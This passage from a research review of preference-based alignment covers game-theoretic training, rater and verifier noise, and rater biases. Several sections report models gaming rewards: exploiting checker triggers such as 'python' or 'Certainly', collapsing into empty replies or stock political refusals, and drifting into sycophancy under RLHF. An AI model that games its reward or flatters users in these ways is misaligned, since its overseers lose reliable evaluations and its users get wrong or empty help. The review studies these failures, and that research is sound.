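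Munos and colleagues suggest that the odd result in the last row comes from "preference hacking", in which the policy adapts too closely to the preference model and to one fixed opponent. But that policy also had the lowest score against the starting model under the training preference model (93.3% with the KL penalty included), and its training was meant to maximise that score. Weak optimisation is therefore at least as likely an explanation. A policy that already wins more than nine matches in ten learns little from playing the same opponent again.

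### A leader and a follower

In the Nash game, neither player sees the other's answer before choosing. Pásztor and colleagues instead use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader answers first and a follower reads that answer and replies with one that raters should prefer. The leader's payoff is the probability that raters still prefer the leader's answer. *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for a different game, in which the policy leads and an adversary replies with the worst plausible preference data.

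Without KL penalties, the follower responds to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The leader then wins 40% of the time with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it picks A, which has the highest worst-case win rate. The leader has no reason to randomise, because the follower sees its actual answer before responding.

| Approach | Policy in the example | Win rate against the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
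| Reward model, almost no KL penalty | Always B | 35%, against A |
| Nash equilibrium | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50%, against any of the three |
| Stackelberg leader | Always A | 40%, against C |

If the follower is fixed, the leader's task is again ordinary reward maximisation, with one score per answer. That score measures the answer's chance of being preferred to the follower's revision of it, whereas a Bradley–Terry score reflects the answer's average win rate.

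The follower is useful on its own when a user can ask for another try. In the example, it produces the sequence A, then C, then B. The first answer is the favourite of 40% of raters, the first two include the favourites of 65%, and all three include every rater's favourite. Independent draws from the Nash policy would include a rater's favourite 34.5% of the time after one draw, 55% after two and 69% after three. However, any system that never repeated an answer would also cover all three in three tries. A revision that most raters prefer to the previous answer is also not necessarily progress, because the fourth answer in the sequence would be A again.

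In practice, one language model plays both leader and follower. As follower, it receives the conversation, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve that answer. Pásztor and colleagues trained small versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on prompts from HelpSteer2. Their preference function treated each of five quality attributes from that dataset (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as a rater. A separate reward model predicted each attribute, and an answer's probability of winning was the share of attributes on which it scored higher. They used the same function to train and evaluate the policies.

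For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the leader beat the original model 73% of the time and the follower beat it 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Nash-MD and 59% for a standard RLHF method. The follower's answers beat the leader's 60.5% of the time. The follower also improved the answers of models it had not trained with, and its revisions of Nash-MD's answers beat those answers 60% of the time. The training mattered, because the original model, given the same instruction to improve the leader's answers, beat them only 36% of the time.

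The advantage over Nash-MD shrank in larger models:

| Size of starting model | Leader's wins against Nash-MD | Follower's wins against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% |

Pásztor and colleagues note that the largest model's leader was still improving when they stopped training, and that different settings might narrow the gap. But at the two larger sizes, the follower needed a second round of writing to match a policy that answered once.

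They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a 70-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers and the scoring adjusts for length, the win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. A DPO model from the same starting point scored 33%. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model has followed instructions, the leader's score rose from 67% to 72%, but the follower's fell to 62%. The follower's revisions therefore appealed more to GPT-4 but followed checkable instructions less often.

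### How common cycles are

A game that handles cycles well is less useful if cycles are rare. Pásztor and colleagues compared 20 answers to each of their validation prompts and found at least one cycle on 57% of prompts. But the five attributes served as the raters, and the preference function favored brevity and simplicity, which can conflict with helpfulness. If five raters ranked 20 answers at random, about 79 of the 1,140 possible sets of three would also form cycles, and practically every prompt would have at least one. In the study, a third of the prompts had between one and nine cycles of any length.

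Many cycles don't affect the outcome. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there must be a cycle if no answer beats all the others, but that a cycle can also exist when one answer does. For example, three answers may beat one another in a circle while a fourth beats all three, and the equilibrium policy then always gives the fourth. So the equilibrium has to mix answers on at most 57% of those prompts.

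Cycles among real raters are hard to count because researchers need many people's views on all three pairs, but most datasets have only one or a few judgements per pair. Chance can also create cycles. If three answers are equally good and a different rater judges each pair, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time.

Munos and colleagues' preference model, at its best, agreed with people on about 78% of held-out comparisons of summaries. A reward model of the same size agreed on about 76%. The small gap is indirect evidence that one score per summary captured most of what could be predicted from those data. Summaries may be an easy case, though, since people probably agree more about them than about political or personal advice.

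The game can give a different result from a reward model even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example, most raters preferred the blunt answer, but a reward model could rank the bland one above it. If the preference model is accurate, the Nash policy gives the blunt answer regardless of which comparisons the developers collect.

### Whether a policy should randomise

Language models already choose among answers at random, so a mixed policy is easy to run. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a test in which the population's preferences over three colours formed a cycle. A model trained towards the equilibrium gave each colour about 33% of the time.

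This variety is welcome when someone asks for a poem or a gift idea. It is harder to defend when two people ask the same question about a medicine or a legal deadline and a random draw gives them different advice. Pásztor and colleagues count the randomness as a drawback wherever users need consistency. The 50% guarantee holds on average over many draws, but each user sees only one answer. In the example, half the users receive A, although 60% of raters prefer C to A.

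Mixing also doesn't represent each group in proportion to its size. B is the first choice of 35% of raters but appears 20% of the time. With only two answers, the one the minority prefers never appears, even if the minority is 49% of the population. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth transformation of the payoffs can make the equilibrium match the raters' preferences exactly.

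Letting users choose from several answers would serve minorities better, but the Nash policy is poorly suited to this. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), a policy that offers k answers can reach a win rate of k/(k + 1), or 75% for three answers, but repeated draws from the Nash policy do not achieve this. When a bare majority prefers one answer to all others, the Nash policy gives that answer on every draw.

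### What voting theory adds

Social choice theory studies methods for turning many people's preferences into one decision and offers standards for comparing them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify the voting rules implicit in common training choices. Bradley–Terry fitting amounts to Borda count. If developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice, a common clean-up step, fitting ranks answers by the number of contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A, B and C each win one contest, so this step would turn B's narrow lead into a three-way tie.

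The Nash policy corresponds to a rule called maximal lotteries. *Jackpot!* cites a proof that this is the only voting rule with random outcomes that satisfies the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. Two other standards bear directly on training:

- Condorcet consistency. If one answer beats every other by majority, the policy should always give it. Borda count can fail this test, as it did with the blunt answer.
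- Smith consistency. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. The policy should give only answers from this set. If a fourth answer, D, lost to A, B and C, the Nash policy would never give it.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* shows that the game meets both standards under a broad range of payoff transformations. The exact size of each win rate therefore matters less than which answer the majority prefers. This helps when a preference model's probabilities are only roughly right, but not when the model gets the majority wrong in a close contest.

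Halpern and colleagues give particular attention to near-copies, since a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the comparison set in the example also contains a paraphrase of A that raters consider exactly as good. A's average win rate becomes 51.7% and B's falls to 48.3%, so the reward model now ranks A first even though nobody's preferences have changed. In the Nash equilibrium, the two versions of A share A's 50%.

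None of these standards accounts for how much an answer matters to anyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss of benefit in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer, and define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of the policy it produces. Each user chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry rule based on their own benefits, with a sharpness s that sets how reliably they pick the answer that benefits them more.

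When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

At a sharpness s of 5, a user picks the better of two answers 99.3% of the time when the answers differ as much as possible. The lowest worst-case distortion any method can guarantee is then 2.53, which means that even the best method may deliver only about 39% of the achievable average benefit. Nash learning matches this bound. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as large when s is large and there is no KL limit. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with s, and it can be unbounded if developers choose pairs in a way that links the two answers. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they do not predict the loss on ordinary prompts.

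Some loss remains, as the Pell Grant example from the previous section shows. The Nash policy leaves the grants out, just as the reward model does, because the answer without them wins 80% of the time. Changing the game can't recover how strongly people preferred an answer, because the comparisons only record which one they chose.

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object to averaging because a policy that usually wins but occasionally gives a catastrophic answer can have the same average win rate as one that never gives such an answer. They replace the average with a risk measure, a formula from finance that gives bad outcomes extra weight, and prove that a single policy playing against itself can still find the equilibrium. In their experiments, safety improved with no statistically significant drop in win rate. The method helps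 only with harms that show up in the preference or safety data.

### The equilibrium of biased preferences

All the guarantees above take the preference probabilities as given. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always gives the longer answer, because a majority prefers it. If raters always favour a slightly longer answer, each policy can beat its opponent by writing more, so at equilibrium both give the longest answer allowed.

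Random errors do much less damage. If a random 20% of choices in the three-answer example were reversed, the winning shares would fall from 65, 75 and 60% to 59, 65 and 56%. Every margin shrinks by the same proportion, so the equilibrium remains 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. With a KL penalty, the smaller margins would leave the policy closer to its starting point.

Pásztor and colleagues found that a flawed preference function can reward useless answers. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the leader and the follower each beat the original model about 85% of the time, the highest scores in that set of runs. Yet the trained model answered every prompt with a short, uninformative message that offered help and asked for more details. Their RLHF baseline also collapsed, giving a stock refusal to discuss political topics. Two of the five attributes rewarded short and simple text, so empty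 replies were a strong strategy in the game, and a better algorithm for finding the equilibrium could have made the model less likely to abandon them.

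## How often raters err, and how much error training tolerates

Random errors shrink every margin between answers without changing how the answers rank, so their harm depends on how common they are. A preference dataset records people's choices but not which ones were mistakes, so researchers can't count errors directly and count disagreements instead.

### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, whose labels the team did not use for training, agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who produced the company's 2022 HH-RLHF data only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose between two responses at random.

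*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rater gives the correct label in two newer datasets, inferring the correct labels from the votes themselves. The average was 65% in MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 raters) and 62% in HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). These figures measure something different from InstructGPT's, so they don't show that these raters were worse. Raters could choose A, B or a tie, so guessing would score 33%, and the average gives ties as much weight as clear wins.

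### How often people repeat a choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rare test of whether people agree with themselves. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

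| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Strong preferences were more stable, but the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could explain it. The researchers still built their reward model on strong preferences alone, which left them 291 of the 821 usable judgements.

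Developers can also keep slight preferences but give them less influence. One method treats "significantly better" as a 95% chance that the answer is preferred and "negligibly better" as a 65% chance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that people pick such numbers by intuition. They instead learn from the data how large a score gap each phrase stands for. On new comparisons, their models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

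### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each rater finds it with probability q, and that mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = q² + (1 − q)².

If raters do better than chance, this gives q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 73% then implies that raters are right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 75%. Raters are right more often than they agree because two raters disagree whenever only one of them is wrong.

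This conversion is optimistic because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If 46% of pairs were so clear that everyone got them right, and the rest were coin tosses, raters would again agree 73% of the time but would be right only 73% of the time. As long as raters never do worse than chance on any pair, 73% agreement is compatible with an average accuracy from 73% to 84%.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists a noise rate of 19–37% for human raters on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The paper defines noise as disagreement with a reference, such as an expert's choice, so some of the noise may come from the expert's errors. If the rater and the expert err equally often and independently, 37% disagreement means that each is wrong about 25% of the time.

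The same formula applies to repeated choices, but it then measures how firmly people lean towards an answer. A repeat rate of 68% would mean people choose the answer they lean towards, which may be the worse one, about 80% of the time.

### What more votes can fix

Taking the majority of several votes on each pair removes some independent errors. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time (all three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time). With five votes the majority is right 84% of the time, but five votes cost five times as much as one.

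Adding more votes doesn't correct a bias that all raters share. Suppose raters are all right on 70% of pairs, and on the other 30% they all choose the longer answer although it is worse. The majority is then right 70% of the time, however many raters vote. Because the raters agree on every pair, the formula above would wrongly estimate their accuracy at 100%.

Real raters and AI judges fall between these extremes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. One of them found that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

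### Flipped labels in preference data

In the two-answer example from the first section, 75% of raters preferred A, the score gap was 1.10, and a policy trained with a KL penalty weight of 0.25 gave A 98.8% of the time. If a random 20% of choices are reversed, A's recorded share falls to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%, the score gap shrinks to 0.62, and the policy gives A 92% of the time. A still scores higher, so the errors act like a stronger KL penalty, and a developer could undo their effect here by lowering the weight to 0.14.

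That calculation assumes unlimited data. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in real training runs on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They needed to know the right labels, so they let a reward model with 11 billion parameters define them. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, the team sorted these into four pairs, and the large model labelled each pair. The team then corrupted a chosen share of the labels in one of three ways:

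- Random flips reversed each label with a fixed probability.
- Stochastic noise reversed labels more often when the two scores were close.
- Gaussian noise added a random amount to each score before the comparison.

They trained the small model on the corrupted pairs with DPO and measured how often its answers beat those of its starting version, with the large model as judge. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made the model slightly worse.

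The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal rates. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help and sometimes hurt, which fits the example above, where random errors already restrain the policy. Discarding low-confidence pairs helped against some kinds of noise.

### The signal factor J

Programs that check answers also make mistakes, though many developers have treated them as exact. Gupta and Joshi report that, in an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by rule-based mathematics checkers, 38.5% were correct, mostly written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Tests of code tend instead to accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of a sample of tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

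These checkers give researchers a cleaner way to study noise than human ratings do, because each answer has a definite right reward of 1 or 0. Let FP be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and FN the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. If errors depend on nothing but whether the answer is right, then:

1. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FN.
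2. A wrong answer earns an average reward of FP.
3. The difference between them is J = 1 − FP − FN.

The usual training algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward, so only the differences between the answers' rewards matter. J is 1 minus the false positive and false negative rates, which makes it 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, for a J of 0.90. A language model used as a checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of 0.50. A rater who picks the better of two answers 84% of the time has a J of 0.68.

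Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. If p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, they find that

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive between p = 0 and p = 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above 0, wrong answers die out; at 0, nothing systematic happens; below 0, training drives out the right answers.

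In this idealised model, any checker better than chance eventually leads to a perfect policy. Noise only slows training, though the slowdown can be large. Late in training, halving the remaining error with a perfect checker means raising the total number of steps to about 1.4 times the number taken so far. If the checker gives any false negatives, the total has to double.

Experiments on Python tasks confirmed the change of direction at J = 0, but scores also depended on which type of error was more common. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

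### How much random error training survives

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards on 50% of the questions, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

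But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, suggest a reason. Their Qwen models had earlier been trained on much more mathematics, and improved steadily over hundreds of training steps. Their Llama models quickly reached high training rewards, even with corrupted answer keys, by memorising answers that their written reasoning didn't support. Further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning let a small Llama model learn from noisy rewards too.

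The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread across answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested noise on coding tasks. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups of answers kept the best score within 2 points of a clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because reversing every reward in a group of right answers leaves them equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group, whereas reversing one makes a right answer score below others that are equally right. But at a 40% rate, whole-group noise left Qwen3 8B about 8 points below the clean runs, with a 95% interval of 4 to 13 points.

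Wrong answer keys pose a different problem because they reward the same wrong answer every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct keys with mistakes the model itself had made. Accuracy fell measurably at noise rates of 20–30%, and by 8.6 points on MATH-500 when every key was corrupted. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this result does not conflict with the more optimistic ones, because they concern different kinds of error.

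They also point out that training with a KL penalty is not guaranteed to reach perfection eventually. It settles at a level that depends on J, and longer training need not close the gap. This matters for RLHF, which normally uses such a penalty. In one study that combined random flips with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though part of this may have come from other settings.

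The evidence for tolerance also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One of those models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, possibly because its earlier training data included the test problems. Some apparent tolerance of noise may therefore reflect abilities the model had before this training.

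### Errors the policy can trigger

The largest losses came from errors that depend on what the policy writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into the checker. Before training, the model was right 20.6% of the time.

| Fault in the checker | Accuracy after training |
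|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while accepting wrong answers that contained the word "python" destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The model began to write imitation code followed by an invented result. These answers scored higher than real attempts at the problem in the group comparison, so training removed the real attempts. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Soon nearly every answer earned full reward, so the model had nothing left to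 learn from and accuracy stalled.

How often the policy initially used the trigger and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average predicted the outcome. The overall error rate predicted it poorly. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the "close enough" rule so that it tolerated only overestimates, or only underestimates, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained model did worse. J also predicts the outcome poorly here, because it starts high when few answers contain the trigger and falls because the policy learns to use it.

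A different Qwen model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so it never found the fault and learned normally. When the faulty rule applied only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it.

False negatives are safer than false positives because the policy can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

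Researchers planted these triggers, but faults in real AI judges have had similar effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers that opened with stock reasoning phrases. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### Errors that change with the policy

Some rewards come from the policy itself, so their errors depend on the answers it currently tends to give. In one common scheme, the policy answers a question many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. Suppose that 10 of 16 attempts reach the same answer, 4 reach a second and 2 a third. If the most common answer is right, all 16 rewards are correct. If the second answer is right, 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, because the 10 wrong attempts earn a reward and the 4 right ones do not.

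Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, show that confident mistakes reinforce themselves. On arithmetic problems, with the total amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Combining the judgements of several different models reduced the self-reinforcement and brought results within 3.6% of training with a real answer key.

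Human error rates can also change during training, because comparisons become harder when a policy's answers are all good. An agreement rate measured on the starting policy's answers may therefore be higher than the rate on the trained policy's answers.

### From checkers to people

Gupta and Joshi largely exclude reward models fitted to human preferences, so their findings apply to RLHF only in part. Errors that the policy can reproduce should be worse than random ones for any reward. It is much less certain that the specific tolerances, such as surviving 40% flips, apply to RLHF.

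One reason is that a noisy checker makes fresh mistakes on each answer, which cancel out over thousands of answers, while raters in RLHF make their mistakes once, in the training data. The reward model then gives the same answer the same score every time. If careless raters happened to favour answers with bullet points in a small dataset, the reward model might learn to favour bullet points. The policy could then exploit this consistent error, even though the raters' original errors were random. More comparisons make this less likely.

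This also helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise hardly mattered. None of their three types favoured a recognisable feature of the text, so the policy had no such feature to exploit. They also used DPO on a fixed set of pairs written by the starting model. The policy never received a reward for new answers, so training could not reinforce new answers that exploited a rating error.

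*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studied noise that depends on features of the answers, including length. The accuracy of every standard method fell sharply as more preferences were flipped, and DPO and SimPO, a related method, were the most sensitive. A method that learned which comparisons were likely to be flipped was the most robust. These experiments show that such noise harms preference training, but not how much more than random noise at the same rate.

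### Weighting raters by reliability

If some raters err more than others, developers can give them less say. Huang and colleagues' method uses two alternating steps, which it repeats until the results settle:

1. Estimate the correct label of each comparison from the votes, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how often their votes match those labels.

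In a simplified case, two raters with an estimated accuracy of 60% choose A, and one with 90% chooses B. If A and B were equally likely to be the better answer before the vote, the odds in favour of B are (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) to (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1), or 4 to 1, so the more accurate rater outweighs the other two. The method then drops comparisons it classifies as ties and gives less weight to those on which reliable raters disagree.

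The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3% for a Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref. For a Qwen model trained with SimPO, it rose from 73.1% to 80.1%, but some other scores fell slightly. Language models judged these tests, so the gains do not show that the people who supplied the ratings would prefer the new answers.

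The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues say that this is a statistical device and need not imply a single correct answer, but it affects who counts as reliable. Suppose 80% of raters like brief answers and 20% like detailed ones, and this taste decides half of all comparisons, while everyone agrees on the rest. The algorithm would estimate an accuracy of 100% for the majority and 50% for the minority. In a choice between two answers, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so the algorithm would give the minority's ratings no weight.

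If three randomly chosen raters decided each comparison by majority vote, the minority would win about 10% of the contested comparisons. Weighting raters by reliability would remove almost all of those wins. But labelling more contested comparisons as ties can protect a minority, because dropping a comparison stops it from pushing the policy towards the majority's taste.

Repeating some questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, could help separate carelessness from a settled minority view. That requires knowing who gave each rating, and HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for a person, so a low reliability score there cannot show whether anyone was careless. Even in MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who rated very few answers.

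## Systematic biases in what raters prefer

A systematic bias is a tendency to favour a feature of answers, such as length, regardless of their quality. Collecting more votes cannot remove a bias that raters share, and the reward model learns it along with their other preferences.

The most studied biases are towards length, formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user. They are hard to measure because good answers often have these features too.

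### When a preference counts as an error

A rater can be right to prefer an answer for its length or tone. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may want one line, and someone who has just lost a parent may want warmth more than information. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, notes that style effects are hard to separate from genuine preference and often reflect ordinary human judgement.

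One way to distinguish a bias from a legitimate preference is to ask whether raters would keep their choice if they knew about the flaws that a feature such as length had hidden. A rater who picked the longer answer because it covered an important exception would keep it, but one who picked it because it looked thorough might not after noticing that the last three paragraphs repeated the first.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, similarly count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They treat agreement with a valid claim as correct, and they have separate categories for contested claims, religious or moral views, and personal experiences that no outsider can check.

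A sincere preference can still be an error if the rater is not the user. A crowdworker may like a chatty tone that would irritate an engineer with a broken server.

### Length and formatting

In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, the answers raters chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected averaged 940, a difference of less than 2%. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and that higher preference scores were associated with worse results on safety-critical criteria.

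Such counts cannot show that length caused the choice. In legal work, for example, a better answer may need to be longer to cover more edge cases. To address this, *JudgmentBench* (2026) used 300 matched comparisons in which the researchers regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which answer was longer. They still warn against treating their estimates as measures of length bias alone.

Another method is to change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for structure, jargon, length, sycophancy and vagueness, then compared the human raters' majority choice with the choices of preference models. In one example, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, but the models gave a higher score to a list of broad, superficial points. A preference model can therefore have biases that the raters lack.

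*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared people with AI judges in several languages. GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. When people called a comparison a tie, which roughly controls for quality, and the AI judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. People's own preference for longer answers was strongest in Hindi, where they chose the longer answer as more relevant in 85.6% of cases.

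Formatting is harder to isolate, because long answers usually contain more headings and lists. *BiasReducer* (2026) selected pairs from the Arena votes in which people chose the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. These pairs are useful for testing reward models, but they cannot show how often people prefer formatting for its own sake, because they include only votes for the shorter answer.

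### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone directly by giving language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. They then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers, using Google or Wikipedia where necessary, and checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Tone of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by researchers |
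|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. The sample contained only about 60 answers per tone, and the researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims.

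This is an error by any standard, since the crowdworkers were trying to find mistakes and missed them. A policy can exploit it by learning to sound sure. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large set of human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This evidence comes from only one model, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary.

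Overall ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, but this figure doesn't isolate a bias, since good answers may simply sound more confident.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used regression to separate the effect of agreement from that of other qualities. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer, with the other features held equal. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

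The team also tested 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the team had picked each false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

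Three years later, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how far each answer in three preference datasets validated the user. The grader had matched the majority of human labels on 92% of test items.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
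| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena.

The datasets differ most when agreeing with the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, whereas Arena's voters are ordinary users choosing what they like. Unlike the estimates from Sharma's regression, these gaps are not adjusted for other differences between the answers,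 such as length.

### How the bias enters the reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how even a gap of a few points in raters' choices passes into the reward and then grows.

For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, the bias statistic B measures how strongly raters prefer answers that endorse the belief to answers that correct it. B is the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, taken over all pairs with one answer of each kind and weighted by how often the starting policy gives each answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, B equals the average score of endorsing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If raters choose the endorsing answer 62% of the time in every such pair, B is about 0.5.

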